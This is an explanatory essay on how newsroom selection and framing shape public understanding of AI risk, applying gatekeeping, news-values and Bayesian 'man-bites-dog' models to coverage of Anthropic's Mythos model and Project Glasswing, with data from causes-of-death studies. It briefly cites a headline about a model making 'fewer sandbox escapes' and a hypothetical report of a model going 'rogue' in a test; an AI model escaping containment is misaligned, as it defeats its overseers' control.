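# How news selection shapes public understanding of AI risk and mitigation

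## News selection and the three kinds of AI story

News selection is the choice of which events become news. Newsrooms receive far more material than they can publish, and readers learn about distant or technical matters largely from what is published. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one such matter, since many people use it but few read the research behind it or follow the drafting of rules for it. Journalists choose events by news values, which are criteria such as surprise, conflict and bad news. This suggests the hypothesis that newsrooms favour stories about new AI capabilities and the harm AI may cause over stories about work to reduce that harm. If so, the public may hear a great deal about dangers and little about remedies, which could affect how people judge the risk, which policies they ask for, and what AI companies gain by publicising safety research.

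The hypothesis is open to dispute because several counts of AI articles find a positive tone or a leading role for industry, and few researchers have counted coverage of remedies.

### How an event becomes news

News of an event can be dropped at several stages before it reaches readers. First, a source makes the event public, as when a company posts an announcement, a university sends out a press release or a court issues a ruling. A reporter then decides whether to cover it, and an editor decides whether to run the story, where, at what length and under which headline.

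Communication scholars call the people in this chain gatekeepers, a term that goes back to the psychologist Kurt Lewin. *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964), first published in 1950, describes a wire editor, called "Mr. Gates", who chose national and international news for a morning paper in the American Midwest with a circulation of about 30,000. For a week in February 1949, he kept every agency dispatch he rejected and wrote his reason on it where he could recall one. The three news agencies sent him about 12,400 column inches of copy, and he used 1,297, roughly a tenth.

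Some of his reasons were personal ("He's too Red"; "Don't care for suicides"), but most of the rest were practical. In White's tally, 640 of the 1,333 reasons concerned lack of space or a late hour. A dispatch with a good chance of making the front page at half past seven might not be worth the remaining space at eleven. An editor can therefore leave a subject out without being hostile to it. Websites have more space, but reporters' time and room at the top of a home page are still limited.

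### Selection and framing

Framing is the emphasis that journalists give to some aspects of a story once they have selected it. An announcement of 7 April 2026 shows how framing differs from selection. The AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company also launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Newsrooms made a selection when they decided whether to cover the announcement or give the space to something else. Those that covered it could still frame it differently, for example with a headline about a model too powerful to release or one about stronger defences.

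The line between selecting news and framing it is less clear than that example suggests, because framing also involves selection. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text. He argued that a frame can define a problem, identify its causes, make a moral judgement and suggest remedies. Many frames do only some of these, and what they omit can matter as much as what they include.

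News coverage can omit a remedy through selection, when a newsroom never runs a story about it, or through framing, when a story about the danger leaves it out. But readers may also learn of a safeguard from the fifth paragraph of an alarming article, and a researcher who counts only headlines will miss it.

### Capability, threat and mitigation stories

A capability story mainly reports something an AI system can newly do. *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat*, a Bloomberg Government editorial from 24 April 2026, opens this way, describing Mythos as "a world-class hacker".

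A threat story is a report whose main news is a harm, a failure or a warning about AI. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 10 April that Anthropic considered its model too dangerous to release, and the headline suggested that the real risks might already be out in the world.

A mitigation story mainly reports work that reduces an AI risk, whether a technical safeguard, a company rule or a law. For example, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic was expanding Project Glasswing, a programme whose first 50 or so partners had been scanning their own code for flaws.

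All three pieces draw on the same announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A story about capability could use the thousands of serious flaws that the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security. For a story about the threat, reporters had the company's warning that such abilities would soon spread, with possibly severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. Those covering mitigation could report that eleven other launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, had joined, and that more than 40 further organisations had access. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and maintainers had already patched the flaws that the company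 described by name.

Publications used this material in different proportions. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) leads with the danger. *Project Glasswing*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, has a headline about using AI to "Bolster Cyber Defenses". Quartz (2026) put both the security initiative and the hacking skill in its opening sentence, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes the capability, the danger and the limited defensive release in its first paragraph. These few pieces are not a representative sample, so they cannot show which type of story was most common, but they do show that the same event could be reported as different types of story.

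Sorting stories by their main news takes judgement, usually guided by the headline and opening. By that test the Semafor item is a threat story, although it also mentions that Anthropic had shared the software with certain companies to strengthen their defences. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) is harder to classify because its headline combines a capability gain with a safety gain (a sandbox is a sealed environment for testing software). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found only 217 fixes after seven months of the programme, against thousands of reported flaws. The article is about a mitigation, but its main news is that the mitigation has fallen short, so one researcher might file it under mitigation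 and another under threat. Such choices can change the totals in a content analysis, which is the systematic coding of a sample of articles by people or software.

### Agenda-setting and efficacy information

Agenda-setting is the effect of the amount of coverage an issue gets on how important people think it is. The classic test is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the emphasis in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The two matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for prominent items, though McCombs and Shaw cautioned that a correlation could not prove the effect. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (2007), Scheufele and Tewksbury explained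 that people easily recall issues they encounter often, and therefore judge them important. They distinguished agenda-setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it.

Efficacy information is information about whether and how people can reduce a danger. The Extended Parallel Process Model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages, predicts that a message about a serious threat will lead people to act against it only if they also have grounds to think that action is possible and would work. Otherwise they manage their fear and leave the danger alone. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* (Hart and Feldman, 2016) combines this theory with ideas from political science and distinguishes three beliefs. Internal efficacy is a person's sense of being able to take political action, and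 an article on how to comment on a draft AI law would be relevant to it. External efficacy is the belief that officials respond to such action, which an article on a legislature that changed a bill after public comments would address. Response efficacy is the belief that the resulting policy would deal with the problem, and the relevant article would cover whether the law reduced harm. Efficacy information can also be negative, as Garrity's count of 217 fixes is. An article may also contain efficacy information without changing what a reader believes. *Shifting the Dial* (Bhargav and Thaker, 2026) found no higher efficacy beliefs among Indian students who had read one climate story with such information.

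If agenda-setting depends on the volume of coverage, stories about AI safeguards and stories about AI dangers should both make AI seem more important. Agenda-setting alone is therefore a reason to care about the number of AI stories, but not much of a reason to care about the mix, unless safeguards count as a separate issue. The case for worrying about the mix rests mostly on efficacy, and it is limited because a mitigation story may contain little that a citizen can use. The Glasswing reports, for example, are mostly about what companies can do with a model that the public cannot obtain.

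### Disproportionate compared with what?

Critics who call AI coverage disproportionate are comparing it with a baseline they think it should match. They use three baselines, and often don't say which.

One standard for coverage is the volume of work being done. If a given share of the work in AI goes into reducing risk, mitigation stories should make up about the same share of AI news. White's figures can illustrate this standard in another field, because he recorded both what Mr. Gates received and what he printed. Science made up 1.7 per cent of the incoming copy and 4.9 per cent of the printed copy, so by this standard the editor over-represented it by a factor of 2.9. Human-interest stories made up 35.0 per cent of the incoming copy and 23.2 per cent of the printed copy, a ratio of 0.66. But Mr. Gates's readers got 63 column inches of science in a week, and few people would call that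 too much.

The example also shows that the result depends heavily on the baseline. White's baseline was agency copy, which reporters and agency editors had already filtered. A critic of AI coverage could count research papers, staff, money or laws, and each would give a different share. Newsrooms need not match any of these shares, since a thousand incremental papers may contain one thing worth telling the public.

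One possible baseline for how much coverage AI threats should get is expected harm, the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss if it happens. On this baseline, the right amount of coverage depends on how dangerous AI is, regardless of what researchers are working on. But informed people disagree about the probabilities, above all for existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01 per cent chance to 800,000. Two editors who accepted this baseline but used these two estimates would differ a hundredfold on how much attention the danger deserves.

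Mitigation stories would then be judged by the harm the work averts, which can differ greatly from the effort put into it. Project Glasswing merited many stories if judged by its money and the names of its partners, but by Garrity's count of fixes, it had averted much less harm by November than its size implied. Still, a single repair in a widely used program may avert more harm than a hundred elsewhere.

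An old ideal in journalism is that news should give readers what they need in order to judge and act. Gieber (1956), who studied telegraph editors like Mr. Gates, wrote that the job ideally required them to choose items appropriate to readers' "needs". More recently, Varma's *Ethical News Coverage of Climate Change Needs to Prioritize Efficacy* argues that ethical climate coverage should put efficacy first. The standard works more like a threshold than a proportion. A voter who wants to weigh a bill on AI needs to know how serious the danger is, which safeguards exist, whether they work and who decides on them, and one good article may supply that where 50 thin ones do not. But somebody has to decide what readers need, and an editor who thinks of them as voters will decide differently from one who thinks of them as workers or investors.

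The same coverage can fail one of these tests and pass another. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 AI stories in a year: 50 on capabilities, 40 on threats and 10 on mitigation. If 5 per cent of spending on AI research goes to safety, mitigation gets twice its share of coverage relative to the volume of work. If AI accounts for a fifth of the expected harm from all the dangers the paper covers, but the 40 threat stories make up only a twentieth of its stories about danger, the paper runs too few threat stories relative to expected harm. If none of the ten mitigation stories explains whether the safeguard worked, mitigation coverage doesn't meet readers' needs, and 30 more stories of the same kind would not change that.

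The expected-harm baseline raises the most serious objection to the complaint about AI news, which is that heavy threat coverage may be accurate if AI risk is large. The Mythos case gives this objection some support. In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. A newspaper that ran many stories about the danger that spring and few about repairs may have described the situation fairly. The low count of fixes in November also supports the objection.

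Judging accuracy in this sense requires an estimate of the risk from outside the news, since the amount of alarm in the press is not evidence of how large the danger is. The size of a danger and whether anyone can reduce it are also separate facts, so every threat story in a year can be true and a reader can still wrongly conclude that nobody is working on the problem. According to the Extended Parallel Process Model, efficacy information matters most when the threat is severe. An editor who believes that AI risk is large therefore has good reason to run many threat stories, and equally good reason to tell readers which safeguards exist and how well they work.

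## Why theory predicts more coverage of threats and capabilities than of mitigation

Scholars have long tried to explain why bad or startling events get more attention than slow improvements. Some listed news values, either by reasoning about what catches people's attention or by reading many newspaper stories. An economist later worked out what readers should conclude if they know that newsrooms prefer unusual events. None of them was writing about AI, so their work gives reasons to expect a shortage of mitigation stories but no evidence that there is one.

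### Twelve factors and a radio dial

The best-known list of news factors comes from *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), in which Galtung and Ruge, two peace researchers in Oslo, asked how events abroad become news. They reasoned mostly from first principles, comparing the world to a vast set of radio stations all broadcasting at once and asking what would catch the attention of a listener turning the dial. They derived eight factors, which they expected to hold in any culture. An event is likelier to become news if it unfolds at a pace that suits the newspaper, is large, has a clear meaning, concerns people or matters close to the reader, fits what people expect, is rare or unpredictable within those limits, has already been in the news, or balances the other items on the page. They added four factors that applied at least in the "northwestern corner of the world", where news favours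 powerful countries, powerful people, events that a reporter can attribute to named persons, and events with bad consequences.

The factor that matters most for coverage of mitigation is frequency, which "The Structure of Foreign News" (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) defines as the time an event needs to unfold and acquire meaning. A murder happens between two issues of a daily paper, so a reporter can tell the whole story the next morning. Building a dam takes years, and the press ignores it until the inauguration.

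Pace also explains part of the preference for bad news. Good things usually take longer to happen than bad ones, as a house takes far longer to build than to burn down. Galtung and Ruge gave three further reasons why negative events become news more easily. First, people agree more readily that an event is bad than that it is good. Second, bad news may match the mood of anxious times. Third, where people regard progress as normal, setbacks are rarer and harder to predict than gains. The third reason depends on the society. Galtung and Ruge expected a society accustomed to decline to over-report improvements, much as newspapers report even the slightest recovery when an important person is dying.

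All four reasons apply to AI safeguards with little change. A team may spend two years reducing the rate at which a model helps with dangerous requests without a newsworthy event on any single day. The result may not be good news for everyone either. A rule that protects the public can reduce a company's sales, and a filter that blocks misuse can also block legitimate use.

Galtung and Ruge expected an event that met more of their factors to be more likely to make the news. An event that is weak on one factor must then be strong on others to be reported, which they called complementarity. Pairing the twelve factors gives 66 hypotheses of this kind. Under one that applies directly to remedies, the less negative an event is, the more it needs to be short and datable. People who want coverage for a slow improvement therefore hold ceremonies, preferably with eminent guests. The two researchers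 thought this gave readers a false idea of how improvements happen, because the planning and painstaking work, mostly by people of no great rank, went unreported. They also complained that readers often hear of something bad "but not about how it has been counteracted", because the response takes so long that the story has left the news. Project Glasswing fits this pattern, since its launch had a date, a sum of money and famous partners, while the repair of software flaws took months and had none of these.

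Their evidence was weaker than the list's later fame suggests. They coded 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers on the crises in the Congo and Cuba in 1960 and in Cyprus in 1964. The data supported some of their hypotheses. For example, people of lower rank appeared in more negative events in 23 of 27 comparisons. There was no clear support for the hypothesis that news from distant countries would be more negative. They had not watched journalists at work and had no independent record of what had happened in the three countries. They concluded that they had hypothesised the factors but not demonstrated them.

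### Two revisions from British newspapers

Harcup and O'Neill (2001) instead started from published stories. In *What Is News?*, they looked for the twelve factors in 1,276 page leads (the main story on a news page) from the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* of March 1999. Clear meaning was the most common factor, found in 589 stories. But reporters learn to write clear opening sentences about unclear events, so the count may have reflected how stories were written more than how they were selected. Suitable pace had a similar weakness, since press officers can time an event and reporters can pick one datable moment out of a long process. Harcup and O'Neill dropped both factors.

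"What Is News? Galtung and Ruge Revisited" combined closeness to the reader and powerful countries into a single category, relevance, and moved expectation and balance into another, the newspaper's own agenda. It split powerful people into the power elite and celebrities, because the old category had put the Spice Girls together with the president of the United States. It also added entertainment and good news, the latter because a surprising number of stories were about rescues, recoveries and prizes. Something negative appeared in 454 of the stories, a little over a third.

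Fifteen years later, in *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) applied their ten news values to 711 page leads from ten British papers, all from November 2014. A story could have several values. They found bad news in 442 of the leads (62 per cent), surprise in 345 (49 per cent) and entertainment in 332 (47 per cent), then follow-ups in 221 and the power elite in 216. Good news came ninth, with 137 (19 per cent). The sample of papers and the definitions had both changed since the earlier study, so the rise in bad news from a third to nearly two thirds does not show that coverage had become more negative.

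The new list has fifteen values. Harcup and O'Neill separated conflict from bad news, and drama from entertainment. They added exclusivity, because newspapers often drew attention to their own polls and investigations, and audio-visuals, because a strong picture can be reason enough to run a story. They also added shareability, the likelihood that people will pass a story on through social media.

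### The list applied to AI

The table below rates the three types of AI story against the fifteen values. The ratings are judgements based on the values' definitions, not counts of articles. The last row adds back a criterion from the 1965 list, whether the story has a datable event. A press officer can arrange an event for almost any story, but that takes effort, whereas a leak or an accident is already an event.

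| News value | Capability story | Threat story | Mitigation story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Often: an early look at a model | Often: a leak or an investigation | Often: an interview or an unseen audit |
| Bad news | Sometimes: jobs at risk | Always | Rarely, unless the safeguard fails |
| Conflict | Sometimes: rival companies | Often: lawsuits, resignations | Sometimes: a fight over a bill |
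| Surprise | Often | Often | Rarely: a working safeguard does what people expected |
| Audio-visuals | Often: a demonstration | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Shareability | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Entertainment | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Drama | Sometimes | Often: an escape, a court case | Rarely, except for a last-minute rescue |
| Follow-up | Often | Often | Often: a response to a danger already in the news |
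| Power elite | Often | Often | Often: governments and large companies |
| Relevance | Often | Often | Sometimes: a law in the reader's own country |
| Magnitude | Often | Often | Sometimes: averted harm is hard to show |
| Celebrity | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Good news | Often: a breakthrough | Rarely | Often |
| News organisation's agenda | Depends on the outlet | Depends on the outlet | Depends on the outlet |
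| Datable event (1965 list) | Usually: a release | Usually: an incident or a warning | Only at a launch, a vote or a signing |

Mitigation fits the news values of exclusivity, follow-up, the power elite and good news, but it fits poorly with bad news, surprise and entertainment, which were the three most common values in the 2014 sample. Its link to the power elite may also help less online than in print. Harcup and O'Neill found the power elite in only three of the 25 stories from British news outlets that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014, compared with fourteen for bad news and sixteen for surprise.

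Under news-values theory, capability and threat stories are about equally newsworthy, for different reasons. Threat stories offer bad news, conflict and drama. Capability stories offer pictures, entertainment and good news, a value whose definition mentions breakthroughs. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect AI coverage to be gloomy overall. It is compatible with largely cheerful coverage led by product launches, provided that safeguards get less attention than launches. A finding that AI news is mostly positive counts against the claim that newsrooms prefer AI threats to AI capabilities, but has little bearing on how they treat mitigation.

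The counts are also limited as evidence about selection. If 62 per cent of the stories available in November 2014 involved bad news, editors who chose at random would have produced about the same figure. Harcup and O'Neill acknowledged in their first study that a content analysis cannot show what editors rejected or never noticed.

### Why successful prevention is a non-event

News outlets report a dam's opening and its collapse, but not the ordinary days when it holds. Engineers must inspect, adjust and repair the dam to keep it standing, and if they do this well, nothing visible changes. The work of AI safeguards is often just as invisible. If a filter stops a chatbot from giving instructions for making a weapon each day, the only trace is a line in a company's log.

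When a filter prevents harm, reporters have no dated event to cover. They also have no victim or survivor to interview, because nobody knows who would have suffered. A cautious journalist has trouble confirming from two sources that the harm would have happened without the filter. The company that runs the filter has an interest in the answer and may want to keep the details from attackers. A threat story needs much less support, because one verified failure is enough to show that failure is possible, while a blocked request is almost no evidence that the filter will stop the next one.

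Prevention can sometimes be visible. A repair made just before an attack can be reported as a narrow escape. An experiment that runs the same model with and without a safeguard can measure the harm averted, and publishing the result creates a dated event to report. A new law comes with votes and signatures, though these show that a remedy was adopted, not that it worked.

Safeguards most often get attention when they fail, because a failure happens on a specific date, is surprising, and often has a victim. Readers may therefore first learn of a safeguard when it fails, and the examples they remember will mostly be failures.

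The preference for negative news can be defended. In *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later*, Galtung (2020) recalled being puzzled by it, but asked "why not?" as well as "why", and gave the example of a driver who sees a flash on the road. A driver with one failing brake needs to hear about it before hearing about the three that work. This justifies reporting a danger promptly, but the driver then also needs efficacy information, starting with the condition of the other brakes.

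### What to infer when newsrooms prefer the unusual

According to an old newsroom saying, "dog bites man" is not news but "man bites dog" is. Nimark (2014), in *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles*, turned this into a model of how people learn about the economy, after setting out the reasoning in a working paper of the same title (Nimark, 2013). He defined a man-bites-dog signal as one that becomes more likely as the event it describes becomes less probable. His example was the Movers segment on Bloomberg Television, which covers the few shares whose prices have changed most that day. A viewer who learns only that a share is on the segment can infer that its price has probably changed a lot.

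Nimark contrasted such news with statistics, which government agencies and similar bodies usually publish on a schedule, whatever the figure turns out to be. Readers therefore learn nothing about inflation from the mere fact that a monthly figure was published, but they do learn something from the fact that a newsroom ran a story, since it might have run a different one.

The mathematics is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Take one unusual outcome and one ordinary outcome. Then:

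odds among reported events = odds among all events × (reporting rate for the unusual outcome ÷ reporting rate for the ordinary outcome)

By definition, the fraction in brackets is greater than one, so unusual outcomes form a larger share of the news than of actual events. For events that newsrooms don't report, a similar formula replaces the two rates with the chances of not reporting each outcome. That fraction is less than one, so a lack of coverage should make a reader think the ordinary outcome more likely. Chahrour, Nimark and Pitschner later added editors' choices to a model of a whole economy using a "news selection function", a rule that links each state of the world to what newsrooms report about it.

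The model does not need to assume a preference for bad news, since an unusual success is as newsworthy as an unusual failure. Mitigation gets less coverage only to the extent that people see a working safeguard as the ordinary outcome. This matches the earlier point that improvement becomes news in a society used to decline.

Nimark also showed that a report can leave a careful reader less certain than no report would. The report's existence makes extreme outcomes seem more likely, which widens the range of possibilities, while its content narrows that range. If the content is vague enough, it narrows the range by less than the report's existence widened it. Suppose, for illustration, that variance measures uncertainty, and that a reader's prior variance is 1 without a report and 4 with one. The reader also has private information with an error variance of 1. Without a report, the reader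 ends up with a variance of 0.50. With a precise report, whose error variance is 1, the figure is 0.44, but with a vague one, whose error variance is 2, it is 0.57. Averaged over days with and without a report, news of this kind still reduces uncertainty. But a short item saying that a model "went rogue" in a test, without saying how often or under what conditions, may be vague enough to increase uncertainty on the day it appears.

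It is unclear how well the model describes real economies. Nimark estimated it on American data from 1981 to 2010, including individual forecasters' survey answers, but a rival version in which public information was available in every period fit best. He found qualified support for his model in the fact that public information mattered more in volatile periods. The arithmetic of selection follows from Bayes' rule alone, so it does not depend on how well the model fits the data. But the model assumes that people know the reporting rates and correct for them, which may not be true of newspaper readers.

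### One test in ten

Suppose researchers run 1,000 safety tests on AI systems in a year and one in ten fails. Newsrooms accurately report half of the failures and 2 per cent of the passes. These numbers are invented.

| | All tests | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Passed | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 | 932 |
| Share that failed | 10% | 74% | 5% |

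Readers see 68 stories, and 50 of them (about 74 per cent) are about failures. Someone who took the news as a fair sample would believe that AI systems fail about three in four safety tests, when the true figure is one in ten.

A reader who knows the reporting rates can correct the distortion. If newsrooms report half of failures and 2 per cent of passes, then 50 reported failures and 18 reported passes correspond to 100 failures and 900 passes, a true failure rate of 10 per cent. The calculation is shorter in odds. Newsrooms are 25 times as likely to report a failure as a pass, so the reader divides the odds in the news, 50 to 18, by 25 and gets 1 to 9. Only this ratio matters, so if newsrooms halved their coverage of both, the proportions in the news and the correction would stay the same.

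Of the 932 tests that made no news, 50 failed, so a reader who knows that a particular test took place and sees no coverage of it should lower their estimate of the chance that it failed from 10 to about 5 per cent.

The correction is only as accurate as the reader's guess at the ratio. A reader who guesses that failures are 10 times as likely to make the news, instead of 25, will estimate a failure rate of 22 per cent, and one who guesses 50 will estimate 5 per cent. Nobody publishes these ratios, and they probably differ between a tabloid and a technical magazine. A complete list of test results would serve the reader better, because it would be a statistic in Nimark's sense and would need no correction.

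A ratio of 25 can arise without any single editor having such a strong preference. Galtung and Ruge described a chain of seven or eight steps between a foreign event and the printed page, and supposed that people at every step would select by much the same criteria. If people at each of eight steps are one and a half times as likely to select a failure as a pass, the ratio at the end is 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 25.6. Editors who looked at their own decisions could find only a mild preference that seems reasonable, even though the whole chain raises the share of failures from 10 per cent to 74 per cent.

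None of this shows how much coverage failures deserve. Judged by expected harm, 50 failures in tests about biological weapons may merit more coverage than the 18 passes, even though that mix of coverage misleads readers about the failure rate.

### Predictions that could fail

News-values theory can be hard to test. *International News*, a critique in the *Journal of Peace Research*, argues that most attempts to test the theory of Galtung and Ruge are far from satisfactory, some of them because they neglect data from outside the media, and that it may be impossible to disprove as a whole. The concern is reasonable. Imagine, as Galtung and Ruge did, that an event needs six of the twelve factors to become news. It can get them in 924 ways, and an analyst who looks at a published story will nearly always find a combination that explains it. The theory is useful for AI only if it yields statements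 that researchers could find to be false:

1. Newsrooms cover a larger share of AI failures and new capabilities than of safeguards of similar importance. A test needs a list of events from outside the news, such as every report that a group of laboratories and regulators issued in a year. If newsrooms covered all three at the same rate, the theory would be wrong about AI, however gloomy the pages looked.
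2. A safeguard that fails gets more coverage than a comparable one that works.
3. Mitigation stories bunch around launches, votes, signings and summits, with little between them, because a slow improvement needs a datable moment.
4. Mitigation stories feature governments, large companies or famous people more often than threat stories do. They lack bad news and surprise, so they need other values to compensate.
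5. The share of mitigation rises soon after a widely covered danger, and drops again once that danger leaves the news.
6. Mitigation loses ground at each step from press release to article, from article to headline, and from headline to the list of most-shared stories. Journalists also stress the danger more than the original announcement did, since Galtung and Ruge expected people at each step to accentuate whatever made an item newsworthy.
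7. Weekly, monthly and specialist publications give mitigation a larger share than dailies do, because slow developments fit their pace better.
8. Where people expect safeguards to fail, one that works gets more coverage than it would elsewhere.

The man-bites-dog model differs most clearly from a simple preference for bad news in its prediction about working safeguards. If editors just prefer bad news, a working safeguard should get little coverage everywhere, but if they prefer the unusual, it should get more where pessimism is common. The prediction that dangers get more coverage than remedies matters most for the hypothesis about AI coverage, but confirming it would not reveal the cause. Editors might cover dangers more because they judge them more important to readers, or because readers click on them. Experiments with headlines can test whether readers do.

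### Forces that pull the other way

AI companies make frequent announcements, which are easy for newsrooms to cover. The linguist Allan Bell, whose additions to the 1965 list Harcup and O'Neill summarised, argued that journalists are more likely to cover events they can schedule in advance and stories that arrive partly written. According to work reviewed in Harcup and O'Neill's later study, hard-pressed newsrooms also tend to use well-prepared press releases and photo opportunities and to avoid stories that are expensive to pursue. Companies, government departments and safety institutes can therefore turn two years of dull safety work into an event with a date, a spokesperson and an exclusive interview. Outside researchers without a press office cannot do this as easily, which may tilt coverage towards the mitigation that companies choose to publicise.

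Announcements are also selective, since a company has more reason to publicise a passed test than a failed one. If companies in the example above disclosed every pass but only one failure in five, newsrooms would report 10 failures and 18 passes, and the share of failures in the news would drop from 74 to 36 per cent. If companies disclosed only one failure in 25, newsrooms would report 2 failures and 18 passes, and the share would fall to the true 10 per cent. The two selections would then cancel out by accident, and readers could not tell that they had. How much companies disclose depends partly on the coverage they expect.

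Follow-up reporting can also favour mitigation. Once a danger has been in the news, editors accept related stories they would have rejected before, including stories about what is being done about it. Bell uses the term co-option for cases where a weak story gets published because it is linked to a strong one. A modest technical safeguard may be reported in the week after a scandal when it would have been ignored a month earlier. This interest is temporary and often ends before the repairs are finished. Follow-up reporting can also produce more bad news, as when a reporter returns to a safety programme and finds it behind schedule.

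Editors' wish for balance works in the same direction. Galtung and Ruge thought that an editor with too many items of one type would lower the bar for something different. Harcup and O'Neill suggested that, amid reports of alleged institutional racism in the police, initiatives to combat racism that would normally go unreported might reach the news pages. Similarly, a long run of AI scares could make room for coverage of safeguards. It may also make the next scare less surprising, because an event has to stand out more when the news is already dramatic.

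A newspaper that campaigns for AI regulation has a reason to cover proposed laws and technical remedies even when they are not surprising or dramatic. But newspapers' own campaigns were a minor influence in the British press in 2014. Harcup and O'Neill detected the paper's own agenda in 51 of 711 stories, the fewest for any news value, though they suspected that finding subtler agendas would require interviewing journalists.

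## Selection effects measured in science, health and climate news

To test whether newsrooms over-report dangers, researchers need a record of events that does not come from the news. Health researchers can use death certificates, which give a cause for almost every death in the United States, and climate researchers can use databases of the climate papers published each year. Comparing these records with the news shows how far the two differ, but not whether the skew starts with the source that supplies the news, the editor who chooses it, or the audience whose attention the editor wants. Other researchers have therefore followed claims from journal to press release to newspaper, or shown different headlines to randomly chosen readers.

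### Causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared national death rates for 41 causes with the number of deaths from each reported in the Eugene, Oregon, *Register-Guard* during alternate months of 1975. Over those 184 days, the newspaper reported no deaths from 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, each of which killed more Americans than homicide did.

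| Cause | Deaths a year per 100 million Americans | Deaths in the newspaper over 184 days | Reporting rate (heart disease = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 360,000 | 49 | 1 |
| All cancer | 160,000 | 25 | 1.1 |
| Stroke | 102,000 | 12 | 0.9 |
| All accidents | 55,000 | 715 | 96 |
| Diabetes | 19,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Suicide | 12,000 | 29 | 18 |
| Homicide | 9,200 | 278 | 220 |
| Tornado | 44 | 36 | 6,000 |

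The last column divides the deaths reported in the newspaper by the death rate. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the rates are national and the newspaper was local. Still, the ratio for homicide is about 220, far higher than the 25 in the invented example of safety tests.

A 1979 study by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, summarised in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), examined coverage of causes of death in two newspapers on opposite coasts. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides, and these tended to be more than twice as long. Both papers had much the same skew, so one editor's taste is an unlikely explanation.

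People's beliefs followed a similar pattern. Volunteers who estimated the number of deaths from each cause put homicide about level with stroke, which killed some 11 times as many people. Across all the causes, their estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in the newspapers. When Combs and Slovic held the true death rates constant, the correlation rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other, so the match was not merely due to estimates and coverage both following the true rates. Combs and Slovic did not conclude that newspapers had caused the errors, since editors may also print what the public already thinks is important.

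Figures from Lichtenstein and colleagues support that caution. In their data, people's estimates correlated at about 0.9 with true death rates but only about 0.55 with newspaper counts. Most people ranked causes of death roughly correctly but misjudged particular ones.

The Oregon group also tested whether a warning would help. They told 30 students that publicity and vividness distort such estimates and asked them to resist the effect. Across 31 pairs of causes, these students did no better than 22 who had received no warning. In a second test, other students saw an earlier group's wrong answers and tried to improve on them. About 54 per cent of the warned students' answers were closer to the truth, against 52 per cent of the unwarned students' answers. This casts doubt on whether readers can make the correction that the man-bites-dog model assumes, although the warned students knew only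 that publicity was uneven, not how uneven it was.

Later studies with larger samples also found a mismatch between news coverage and causes of death. *Relative risk in the news media* (Frost, Frank and Maibach, 1997) compared a year of American deaths with samples of national print media. Tobacco received 23 per cent of the copy that would have matched its share of deaths. Isch's *Death in the news* reports his study of 14 risks between 1999 and 2020, which found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2 per cent of the changes in coverage.

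One replication found an exception, a slow and undramatic cause of death that received heavy coverage. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) ranked underlying causes, such as tobacco and diet, instead of the diseases on death certificates. Poor diet received the most media attention, ahead of motor vehicles and firearms. Tobacco, responsible for nearly 16 per cent of deaths in 2017, received the least. Overall, the rankings by deaths and by media attention were unrelated (a correlation of −0.02).

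The most recent comparison is Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), by Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu. They took 15 causes that accounted for 76 per cent of American deaths in 2023 and counted articles about each in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 per cent of these deaths and received 7 per cent of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. The three outlets had a similar mix of coverage despite their different politics. Acisu (2025), who documented the method, found much the same mix across more than 200 American news sources.

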